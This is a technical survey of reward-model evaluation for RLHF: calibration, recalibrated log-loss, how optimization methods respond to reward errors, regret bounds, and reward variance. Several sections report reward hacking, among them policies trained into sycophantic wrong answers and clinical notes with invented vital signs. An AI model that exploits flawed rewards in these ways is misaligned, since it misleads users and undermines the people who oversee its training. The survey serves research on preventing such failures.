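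In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 12.7% to 1.0%. On movie reviews labelled positive or negative, it reduced a language classifier's ECE from 6.6% to 1.8%. When they gave each class its own scaling factor, the fitted factors were nearly equal, which suggests that most of the miscalibration they measured came from the overall scale of the logits.

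*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results both before and after temperature scaling, because differences in models' overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. The same problem can arise when comparing checkpoints whose margins have grown by different amounts.

### Loss after recalibration as an estimate of refinement error

The main theorem of Berta and colleagues connects recalibration to the split derived above. Suppose a developer may replace each predicted probability q with any other number g(q), as long as all pairs with the same prediction get the same replacement. For a proper score, the best replacement in each group is the observed frequency f. It removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error, so

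refinement error = lowest loss that any function g can achieve,

calibration error = original loss − that lowest loss.

The theorem allows both errors to be estimated without sorting predictions into bins. The developer fits a recalibration function g, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error. On a finite set of pairs, g has to be restricted. Nearly every pair has its own margin, so an unrestricted g could assign each pair its recorded outcome and reach a loss of zero. The paper therefore restricts g to temperature scaling, which has only one parameter to fit. The log-loss after temperature scaling is called the recalibrated log-loss.

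This estimate is exact if the margins in favour of the preferred response follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. A pair with margin z then has true log-odds of 2μz/s², so the correct temperature is s²/(2μ). With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, the temperature is 2. Accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ/s, about 69% in this example, and the refinement error also depends only on μ/s. With unlimited held-out data, accuracy and recalibrated log-loss would therefore rank such checkpoints identically, while ordinary log-loss might not. Real margins may not be normal, but the example suggests that disagreements between accuracy and log-loss within one run may often come from the scale of the margins, and that recalibrated log-loss should usually agree with accuracy.

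Recalibrated log-loss also depends on the size of the margins, which accuracy ignores. If two checkpoints each rank 70% of pairs correctly, but one makes its mistakes mostly on pairs with small margins, that checkpoint's large margins are more reliable and its recalibrated log-loss is lower.

### What happened when classifiers stopped on refinement error

Berta and colleagues first tracked the two errors while training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Calibration error reached its minimum early, refinement error reached its minimum later, and total log-loss was lowest in between. They had switched off weight decay, a common form of regularization, to make the overconfidence more pronounced, so the gap between the minima may be smaller in ordinary training.

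They propose picking the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, then applying temperature scaling to the chosen model. To test this rule, they trained ResNet-18 and a wider network ten times each on three image data sets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They turned regularization back on, held out 10% of the training images for validation, and compared four ways of choosing the epoch. The table gives the average log-loss on test images, always after temperature scaling.

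| Network and data | Chosen on log-loss | Chosen on Brier score | Chosen on accuracy | Chosen on recalibrated log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Wide network, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Wide network, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
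| Wide network, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Choosing on recalibrated log-loss instead of ordinary log-loss reduced test loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and by 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, but made almost no difference on SVHN. It also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 95.1% for ResNet-18, and from 95.9% to 96.3% for the wide network. Choosing on accuracy or the Brier score gave test accuracies similar to those from recalibrated log-loss, with all three within 0.3 percentage points of one another on each data set.

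The rule's advantage in log-loss comes partly from the experiment's design, which scores the chosen models on the same quantity that the rule minimizes on validation data. The accuracy results matter more to a developer who cares mainly about ranking. They suggest that choosing checkpoints by ordinary log-loss can stop training too early, but they give little reason to prefer recalibrated log-loss to accuracy.

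The paper also tested two kinds of neural network and boosted decision trees on 196 tabular data sets. Choosing on recalibrated log-loss again helped on most of the larger data sets, and it often gave better accuracy than choosing on log-loss. Sometimes it even beat choosing on accuracy itself, perhaps because accuracy is noisy on a finite validation set. Choosing on accuracy often led to a poor log-loss, even after temperature scaling. On average, training stopped earliest with log-loss, later with the Brier score, and late with accuracy. Inflated margins affect the Brier score less than log-loss, and the paper suggests using the Brier score if developers don't want to fit a temperature at every epoch.

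With small data sets, the results were too noisy to favour either rule. The advantage of recalibrated log-loss became clear at about 10,000 examples, including about 1,600 for validation. Preference labels are noisier than most labels in these experiments, so reward models may need more held-out pairs than that. Fitting the temperature on the same pairs used to compute the score matters much less. It makes the score too low by roughly 1/n, or 0.001 for 1,000 pairs, and by about the same amount for every checkpoint. In the tabular experiments, reusing the pairs in this way worked as well as cross-validation.

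Calibration error can reach its minimum before or after refinement error does. In the paper's analysis of logistic regression with many features, the strength of regularization varied instead of the number of epochs. When most features were about equally informative, calibration error usually reached its minimum at stronger regularization than refinement error did, which corresponds to stopping earlier. When a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, the order was reversed. Choosing the regularization strength by refinement error reduced the loss in both cases, by up to 25% where the two minima were far apart.

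All these tests used ordinary classifiers, for which the prediction is the final product. None involved a reward model or a policy trained against one. They support using recalibrated log-loss to find the checkpoint with the most informative predictions, but they do not show whether training against that checkpoint produces the best policy.

### Reward models trained past the first epoch

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) studies why reward models overfit so quickly. It starts with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second responses, but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 27%. If it does, fully minimizing the training loss pushes its reward infinitely far above the first response's. A policy that picks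 the response with the highest learned reward then picks the third and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

Stopping early prevents this. If all rewards start equal, one step of gradient descent over the whole data set gives each response a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about 462 for the first response, but at most 1 for the third, so the single comparison has almost no influence yet, whatever its outcome. Repeated passes remove this protection, because the loss on the rare comparison keeps falling as its margin grows.

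In the next experiment, reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The comparisons were relabelled using the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold reward. With standard training, held-out log-loss began to rise after one or two epochs. Unlike in the CIFAR-100 experiment, test accuracy also dropped significantly, so continued training was damaging the ranking too, and temperature scaling could not have undone that. Accuracy did not fall in the same way on OpenAI's summarization comparisons.

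Their remedy is to change the labels during training. After each epoch, each pair's label is replaced by a weighted average of its old label and the model's current prediction, with the prediction weighted 0.7 in these experiments. Where the data contain many similar comparisons, the model learns the preference before the labels have changed much. The labels of rare comparisons move towards one half, so the model's margins on those pairs stay small. With this method, held-out log-loss kept falling until training converged.

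For each method, Zhu and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and used it to train a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. The gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the standard reward model but kept rising with the smoothed labels. Selecting on log-loss was not enough to prevent overoptimization. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, far below those in OpenAI's experiments. Coefficients are not strictly comparable across reward models, but such a weak penalty probably made overoptimization more likely. On the summarization data, the two methods differed little in held-out loss and accuracy, yet the resulting policies differed significantly in gold reward. They did not train policies with checkpoints selected by accuracy, so their results don't show which criterion would have done better.

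Another way to restrain the margins is to penalize confidence directly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model to output a probability distribution over how likely people are to prefer a response, and penalizes its divergence from a uniform distribution. If the penalty has weight λ, the loss on a training pair is lowest when the predicted probability is (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ). That is 67% for a weight of 1 and 92% for a weight of 0.1, which corresponds to a margin of 2.4. The optimal margin is therefore finite, however long training lasts. The paper's proof covers the loss on a single pair and does not limit the errors on responses that a policy discovers later.

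### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling rescales every margin by the same factor, but a reward model may be overconfident on some kinds of prompt and underconfident on others. Suppose half the held-out prompts are mathematics questions and half are open-ended requests. In every pair, a checkpoint gives the response it scores higher an 80% probability of being preferred. It is right on 95% of the mathematics pairs and 65% of the others. Its overall accuracy is therefore 80%, so its ECE is zero and the best single temperature is 1. Its log-loss is 0.500.

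With separate temperatures, the developer would more than double the margins on mathematics (temperature 0.47) and more than halve them on open-ended requests (temperature 2.24). The average log-loss would be 0.423, which is 0.077 lower than with one temperature. Recalibrated log-loss with one temperature includes that 0.077 as refinement error, although the checkpoint's ranking does not cause it. A comparison between two checkpoints could therefore still depend on confidence if continued training inflates the margins more in one category than in another.

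Results from existing reward models suggest that confidence may work differently across categories. *Calibrated Preference Learning* measured the ECE of models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the best of four responses. It converted each model's four rewards r₁ to r₄ into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options, in which response i comes first with probability

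exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)).

Models with a low ECE tended to have high accuracy. The correlation was strongest for the categories that test safety and whether a response stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The paper suggests that quality varies gradually in the first two categories, while in mathematics a small error can make the whole answer wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

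This is weak evidence for using ECE to select checkpoints. The study compares unrelated reward models, and its ECE concerns the best of four responses, not pairs. Some of the correlation may also be automatic, because if two models are equally confident and both overconfident, the less accurate one has the larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

A developer could fit one temperature per category of prompt. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a similar method for classifiers, which fits one temperature per class by minimizing ECE on validation data. For reward models, log-loss would be a safer target, because even an uninformative model can have an ECE of zero. Separate temperatures would not change the ranking within any pair, because both responses share a prompt. But every category would need enough held-out pairs, and a set of 2,000 spread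 evenly over ten categories has only 200 in each. Separate temperatures also could not correct errors that vary within a category, such as overconfidence about long responses.

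## Which errors in a reward model change the optimized policy?

Errors in a reward model, such as making every margin too large, don't always affect the policy. Best-of-n sampling, KL-regularized training and GRPO are each unaffected by some changes to the rewards. If an error doesn't affect the chosen method, a held-out score that penalizes it can lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint. Other errors barely affect the held-out score but ruin the policy.

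Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the results of any of the three methods or the held-out scores. They differ in how they respond to changes in the scale of the rewards and to distortions that affect some rewards more than others.

### Best-of-n sampling depends only on order

Since best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards, stretching some gaps between them and shrinking others changes nothing. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formula. Rank all the responses the policy might write to a prompt by their learned reward, and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random response is equally likely to have any position. The best of n has a position below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its position is n uⁿ⁻¹. If Q(u) is the average true quality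 of responses at position u, then

expected true quality = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The reward model affects the result only through Q. True quality can fall as n grows only if Q falls over some range, where higher-ranked responses are worse on average. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that quality changes direction at most once as n grows, but it could change direction more often if Q rises and falls repeatedly.

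Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n sampling both depend only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, but they weight ranking errors differently. At n = 64, 47% of selected responses come from the top 1% of the ranking, while only 2% of random pairs contain such a response. Accuracy on random pairs therefore measures how well the reward model selects responses in best-of-2 sampling, but is weak evidence of how well it does so in best-of-64.

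Developers can also train a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling, which avoids generating n responses each time. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) shows that the training objective depends only on the ranks of the rewards. As with best-of-n sampling itself, reward errors that preserve the ranking therefore don't change the optimized policy.

### KL-regularized training depends on margins divided by β

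For one prompt, KL-regularized training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that does this best is

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve for the reward, r(y) = β ln[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. For any policy π,

objective = β ln Z − β KL(π, π_r).

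The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_r. The same equation gives the policy regret, the true quality lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. If true quality includes the KL penalty and π* is the policy that maximizes it, the regret is exactly β KL(π_r, π*). *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, uses the same identity.

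For two responses to one prompt, Z cancels, and the optimum has a simple form:

new log-odds = reference log-odds + margin/β.

An error of δ in the margin therefore multiplies the odds between the two responses by exp(δ/β). With β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. PPO runs usually stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how much a weak penalty can amplify small errors.

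The reward margin and β affect the optimized policy only through their ratio, so a developer who tunes β separately for each checkpoint can ignore the scale of that checkpoint's rewards.

A single β can't correct a scale that differs between prompts. The previous section described a checkpoint that needs a temperature of 0.47 on mathematics questions and 2.24 on open-ended requests. Training on its uncalibrated rewards would be like training on calibrated rewards with β about twice as large on mathematics and less than half as large on open-ended requests. The policy would therefore change most on open-ended requests, where the reward model is least reliable.

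### GRPO cancels the scale for each prompt

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which removes any scale factor, even one that differs between prompts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward. The normalization therefore doesn't change the penalty, and the balance between reward and penalty doesn't depend on the reward model's scale.

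Uneven distortions of the reward still matter in groups larger than two. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of two the advantages are always 1 and −1, so only the order of the rewards matters. In very large groups, the reward term approaches the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. One very high reward then raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which changes the advantage of every other response.

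A reward model can reverse an update even when it ranks every pair correctly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2, and the reward model gives them 0, 1.5 and 10. The middle response is above the true mean of 1.17 but below the learned mean of 3.83, so its advantage is negative when it should be positive. To first order, and ignoring the effects of other responses, the sign of the advantage alone decides whether an update makes a response more or less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that wrong signs often cause a policy to exploit errors in its reward model. The paper's method gives less weight to responses whose sign would flip after a small change to the reward model's last layer. In most tests, the resulting policies did better than those from competing methods, as measured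 by a gold reward model.

Normalization also discards correct information about how small the margins are. If a group's responses are equally good and a well-calibrated reward model gives them margins of about 0.01, GRPO enlarges those margins until they count as much as real differences in quality on another prompt.

Some variants of GRPO preserve the scale of the rewards. Dr. GRPO, which Ono and colleagues use, subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (2025) studies training on the sum of several reward functions and proves that rescaling one of them can change which responses ordinary GRPO favours. The scale of both rewards therefore matters when a developer adds a safety reward to a helpfulness reward.

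The table shows which changes to the rewards affect the held-out scores and the optimized policy.

| Change to the rewards | Accuracy | Log-loss | Recalibrated log-loss | Best-of-n | KL-regularized optimum | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant for each prompt | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply all by one factor | same | changes | same | same | same if β is rescaled | same |
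| Multiply by a different factor for each prompt | same | changes | changes | same | changes | same |
| Stretch unevenly, keeping the order | same | changes | changes | same | changes | same only in groups of two |

Pairwise accuracy suits best-of-n sampling, and log-loss measured after recalibration suits KL-regularized training with a tuned β. Ordinary log-loss also depends on the overall scale of the rewards, which affects the policy only if β is fixed.

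### A checkpoint with good probabilities and a bad policy

Suppose the reference policy can write only three responses to a prompt. Checkpoint X multiplies the true rewards by 5. Checkpoint Y gives the two common responses their true rewards but gives the rare, bad one a very high reward.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward from X | Reward from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
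| Good | 0.39 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.01 | −2 | −10 | 6 |

Each held-out pair consists of two different responses sampled from the reference policy, and labelers choose between them with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true rewards. About 96% of the pairs compare the ordinary response with the good one, which labelers prefer 73% of the time. With unlimited pairs, the scores are as follows.

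| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Log-loss | Brier score | ECE | Recalibrated log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73.8% | 1.337 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.571 |
| Y | 70.5% | 0.765 | 0.225 | 0.037 | 0.678 |

Y scores better than X on log-loss, the Brier score and ECE, because it predicts the exact probability on 96% of the pairs. X is so overconfident that its log-loss and Brier score are worse than those of a model that always predicts 50%. A developer who discarded checkpoints with an ECE above 0.05, the limit in *RewardUQ*, would keep Y and discard X. X scores better on accuracy and recalibrated log-loss. Dividing X's rewards by its best temperature, 5, recovers the true rewards and so gives the lowest possible log-loss.

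The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.37. Optimizing fully against Y with β = 1 raises the probability of the bad response from 1% to 71%, and the average true reward falls to −1.23. Optimizing against X with β = 5 gives exactly the policy that the true rewards would give with β = 1, and the average true reward rises to 0.64. With β = 1, optimizing against X raises it to 0.99, but the policy moves much further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.88 compared with 0.13 at β = 5. The larger shift does no harm here, but with a real language model it could take the policy to responses on which the reward model is less reliable.

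A stronger penalty makes Y less harmful. With β at about 9, training against Y raises the true reward slightly, to 0.376. With β below about 5, the policy is worse than the reference, so Y produces overoptimization as the penalty weakens. Temperature scaling would divide Y's rewards by 4.0, which would raise the true reward after training with β = 1 from −1.23 to 0.36. This is still no better than the reference policy.

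Best-of-n sampling with Y shows the same rise and fall. The true reward reaches 0.78 at n = 6, falls below 0.37, the reference policy's true reward, at n = 24, and is −0.42 at n = 64. With X, the true reward reaches 0.95 at n = 6 and keeps rising towards 1. Y is therefore usable for choosing among a few responses but harmful for choosing among many.

Under GRPO, X and Y give identical advantages in any group without the bad response, because normalization removes the difference in scale. About 8% of groups of eight contain the bad response. In a group with five ordinary responses, two good ones and one bad one, the true rewards and X both give the good responses an advantage of 1.15 and the bad one −2.31. Y gives the good responses 0 and the bad one 2.58, so an update using Y makes the bad response more likely and does not directly reinforce the good ones.

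### What accuracy implies when errors are random

Y's error falls on a single rare response. If errors are instead independent noise spread over all responses, accuracy alone determines how much optimization improves quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of error by treating the learned reward as the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let d be the share of the learned reward's variance that comes from the true reward.

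Wen and colleagues calculate accuracy numerically from d, but there is also a simple formula. For two random responses, the difference in true reward and the difference in learned reward are normal variables with correlation √d. After scaling each to variance 1, we can write them as U and √d·U + √(1 − d)·V, where U and V are independent. The point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two differences have opposite signs in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(√d), out of a full circle of 2π. The reward model therefore ranks the pair wrongly with probability arccos(√d)/π, and

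accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

In this model, responses whose learned reward is c above average have a true reward d·c above average. If optimization raises the learned reward by s of its standard deviations, it raises the true reward by √d·s of the true reward's standard deviations. For best-of-n sampling, s depends only on n. For KL-regularized training, s is √(2K) at a KL divergence of K. At the same n or K, optimizing the learned reward therefore improves true quality by √d times as much as optimizing the true reward would.

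| Accuracy | d | Fraction of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Between 70% and 80% accuracy, each additional percentage point adds about two percentage points of the possible gain. In this model, more optimization always helps, so overoptimization never occurs. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, some reward models were far from the predicted curve, and true quality sometimes fell as optimization continued.

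The formula also requires accuracy measured against the true ranking, which noisy labels don't provide. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of 68%. Using 68% in the formula gives a d of 0.29 instead of 0.65.

Another assumption is that the noise is normal. When a response gets an extremely high reward s, either its true reward is high or the noise is large. The likelihood ratio for a true reward of 1 rather than 0 is the noise density at s − 1 divided by the density at s. For normal noise, this ratio grows without limit as s increases, so the highest-scoring responses are reliably good. For Laplace noise, which has exponential tails, the ratio levels off, and so does the gain from a larger n. For heavy-tailed noise such as Student's t, the ratio falls back toward 1, so an extreme score carries almost no information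 about quality.

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating best-of-n sampling with n up to 512. With the four heaviest-tailed Student noise distributions, true quality eventually fell at every tested correlation between learned and true reward. The fall was later and smaller when the correlation was higher.

The noise may also depend on the true reward. If bad responses get noisier scores than good ones, the highest scores go mostly to bad responses, even when the noise is normal. In these simulations, best-of-n sampling could do worse than picking a response at random. Quality started to fall in cases with accuracy as high as 0.828, for which the formula above would have predicted 86% of the possible gain.

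Real reward models may fail this way less often. Gui and colleagues also examined 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. Accuracy was almost as good as a measure based only on the top ranks at identifying cases where limiting n would help (0.972 versus 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Such cases were rare, however, and sets of 32 responses would miss errors that appear only in much larger samples.

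### From low log-loss to low regret

Without assuming any particular kind of noise, a low log-loss still limits the regret if the held-out data cover the responses that the optimized policy writes. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, with a true margin m* and a learned margin m on some pair. The excess log-loss is zero at m = m*, and its second derivative with respect to m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). If no margin, true or learned, is larger than M, this derivative is at least s(M) = σ(M)(1 − σ(M)), so

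excess log-loss ≥ ½ s(M)(m − m*)².

A small excess log-loss therefore means small errors in the margins, but the guarantee weakens quickly as margins grow. The factor s(M) is 0.20 for margins up to 1, 0.10 for margins up to 2, and 0.007 for margins up to 5. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives a similar bound, with a factor that is exponential in the range of the rewards.

Let e(y) be the error in the reward of response y. For two independent responses to the same prompt, the average squared error in the margin is twice the variance of e, so the variance of e is at most the excess log-loss divided by s(M). An error that is constant across responses to the prompt doesn't change this variance, and it wouldn't affect the policy either.

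The last step goes from the data to the policy. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove that, with β defined as above,

regret ≤ C × (variance of e on the data) / (2β).

The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability in the data. Strictly, it is the largest such ratio for any policy optimized against a mixture of the learned and true rewards. Their proof moves gradually from one reward to the other and adds up the variance of the error under each policy along the way. That variance can be at most C times the variance on the data. Combining the steps gives

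regret ≤ C × (excess log-loss) / (2β s(M)).

With margins up to 2, a coverage factor of 3, β = 1 and an excess log-loss of 0.005, the regret is at most 0.07. The bound is much less useful for checkpoint Y. The optimized policy writes the bad response 71 times as often as the reference policy, so the coverage factor C is 71. The variance of Y's error is 0.63, which bounds the regret at 22. The bound from the excess log-loss alone is over 1,300. The actual regret is 4.4. No policy over these three responses could have a regret above 7.1, so neither bound rules out any possible regret.

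A weak KL penalty loosens the bound both because β appears in the denominator and because it affects C. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses the fact that if rewards lie between −B and B, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(2B/β). For B = 1, that limit is 7.4 when β is 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ when β is 0.05. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses the same kind of limit to prove that KL-regularized learning needs relatively few samples. The limit is always finite, but with the coefficients OpenAI used, it may be too large to give a useful guarantee.

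A less strict measure averages over responses instead of taking the worst one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines coverage as √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the policy's responses and the training data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most the coverage times the root-mean-square error on the data. For Y, coverage is 7.1 and the root-mean-square error on reference responses is 0.8, so the limit is 5.7. The actual average absolute error is also 5.7 under the optimized policy, compared with 0.08 under the reference policy.

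The bound doesn't rank checkpoints by log-loss, because C depends on the policy that each checkpoint produces. It also penalizes X for a difference in scale that adjusting β can correct. If the developer divides each checkpoint's rewards by its fitted temperature before training, the bound uses the excess recalibrated log-loss instead. This is zero for X, so the bound correctly gives zero regret.

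Other guarantees replace the coverage condition with an assumption about the size of the reward error. *PoEM* assumes that the learned reward is within ε of the true reward on every response, apart from a constant for each prompt. It shows that the KL divergence between the optimal policies for the two rewards is then at most ε²/(2β²), and the regret is at most ε²/(2β), whatever the data cover. But a finite set of held-out pairs can't establish that the error is small on every possible response.

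*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares two ways of using a learned reward. A greedy policy, such as best-of-n sampling, picks the response with the highest learned reward. It needs data covering every policy it might end up choosing, because a single overrated response anywhere could change what it picks. A pessimistic policy, which marks down uncertain rewards, needs weaker coverage but is harder to implement.

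All these bounds also assume that some true reward explains people's choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward that best fits them depends on which responses labelers compared. So even with unlimited data, the reward model with the lowest log-loss on the reference policy's responses may not be the best fit for the optimized policy's responses.

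### Low held-out error does not guarantee low regret

Without coverage, no threshold on a held-out score is strict enough. Suppose a fraction ε of the reference policy's responses are bad, and a reward model puts them L above all the others, which it scores equally. Random held-out pairs contain a bad response at most 2ε of the time. The mistake therefore lowers accuracy by at most 2ε. It raises log-loss by at most 2εL, compared with predicting 50% on those pairs. But the optimized policy's odds of writing a bad response are

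ε/(1 − ε) × exp(L/β).

Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores bad responses L higher than all others, where ε is the share of responses that are bad before optimization and β is the KL penalty coefficient. The optimized policy writes bad responses 95% of the time if L is about β ln(19/ε). If one response in a million is bad, that is 16.8 when β is 1 and 0.84 when β is 0.05. Even with an L of 16.8, the mistake adds at most 0.00003 to the log-loss, and a set of 1,000 held-out pairs has only a 0.2% chance of including a bad response. If bad responses are rarer still, L has to be slightly larger to produce an equally bad policy, but the effect on log-loss shrinks towards zero.

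This argument assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which a real run may never do. PPO learns only from responses that the policy writes. Stiennon and colleagues trained for a million episodes, and at the initial policy's rate, a one-in-a-million response would appear about once in a run of that length. Errors on 1% of responses are a greater danger in practice. So are errors that grow gradually with a feature such as length, because training can find them step by step.

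Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the effect of such errors with a language model that answered trivia questions after the user stated a wrong belief. They allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the optimal policy exactly. The model originally gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, with a KL coefficient equivalent to 0.25, raised this to 37.7%. They then drew 256 answers from the original model and replaced the judge's scores for these with the true ones, but the optimized policy's error rate stayed above 33%. About 97% of the sampled answers were correct, so the corrections rarely reached the answers that the judge overrated. When they drew the 256 answers from a distribution that gave more weight to answers the optimized policy might favour, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

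The paper reports a similar problem in actual training. A judge scored clinical notes for completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight scored notes from the original policy, which rarely invented vital signs. After 128 training updates against the revised judge, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. When the eight notes came from the reweighted distribution instead, the share was 1.0%.

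## Can an accurate reward model still train a policy slowly?

The regret bounds in the previous section describe the policy that optimization would eventually reach. Real training runs stop after a fixed number of updates, often a few passes over the prompts, so the speed of improvement matters too. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy usually generates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and tested it on language models.

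### Reward variance

Let V be the average reward of a policy's responses to a prompt. Then

reward variance = average of (reward − V)² over the policy's responses to that prompt.

Reward variance under the policy equals half the average squared margin between two responses drawn independently from that policy. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so it does not measure the variance. For example, doubling every reward quadruples the variance and leaves accuracy unchanged. Measuring reward variance requires no human labels, but the result depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

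### Why low variance slows training

The simplest case is a policy with a separate adjustable logit for each response. The derivative of V with respect to the logit of response y is π(y)(r(y) − V). No probability exceeds 1, so

squared length of the gradient = Σ π(y)²(r(y) − V)² ≤ Σ π(y)(r(y) − V)² = reward variance.

The norm of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy's likely responses all get about the same reward, the objective is almost flat around the current policy. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference policy.

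A small initial gradient would matter little if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which prevents this. For a language model trained in very small steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average initial reward variance)^(−1/3).

The lower bound on training time holds for gains in true quality as well as in the learned reward. Its constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits. Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. High variance does not guarantee fast training, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

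### How a less accurate reward model can do better

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses. A perfectly accurate reward model gives them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, from worst to best. A less accurate one gives them 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 1. It identifies the best response but orders the other three backwards, so it ranks three of the six pairs correctly. Its reward variance is 0.184, compared with 0.000125 for the perfect model, and the initial gradient on the best response's logit is about 50 times as large. Without a KL penalty, both reward models would eventually lead the policy to the best response, but after a short run the policy trained with the 50% accurate model would be much better.

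Razin and colleagues prove a general version for policies with separate logits. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and another with an accuracy of at most 2/N, for N possible responses, that makes it fast. The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so two equally accurate reward models can also train a policy at very different speeds. This result does not apply to best-of-n sampling, for which a perfect ranking is always optimal.

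The starting policy matters because responses it rarely generates contribute little to the reward variance. Suppose a policy has two possible responses and the reward model scores the better one higher by d. If p is the probability of the better response, the reward variance is p(1 − p)d², and the log-odds of the better response grow at a rate of 2p(1 − p)d. They grow about 25 times as fast when p is 0.5 as when it is 0.01. The starting policy can also determine which of two reward models works faster. If two responses are good and each reward model gives a high reward to only one of them, each model works quickly for policies that already generate that response fairly often, and slowly for policies that almost never do.

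### Experiments with language models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to follow instructions and used it as the initial policy. Their gold reward was ArmoRM, a published reward model. They trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, with labels from the gold reward. The five differed in the share of prompts with on-policy pairs, which are pairs of responses written by the initial policy. The other prompts kept the data set's original off-policy pairs.

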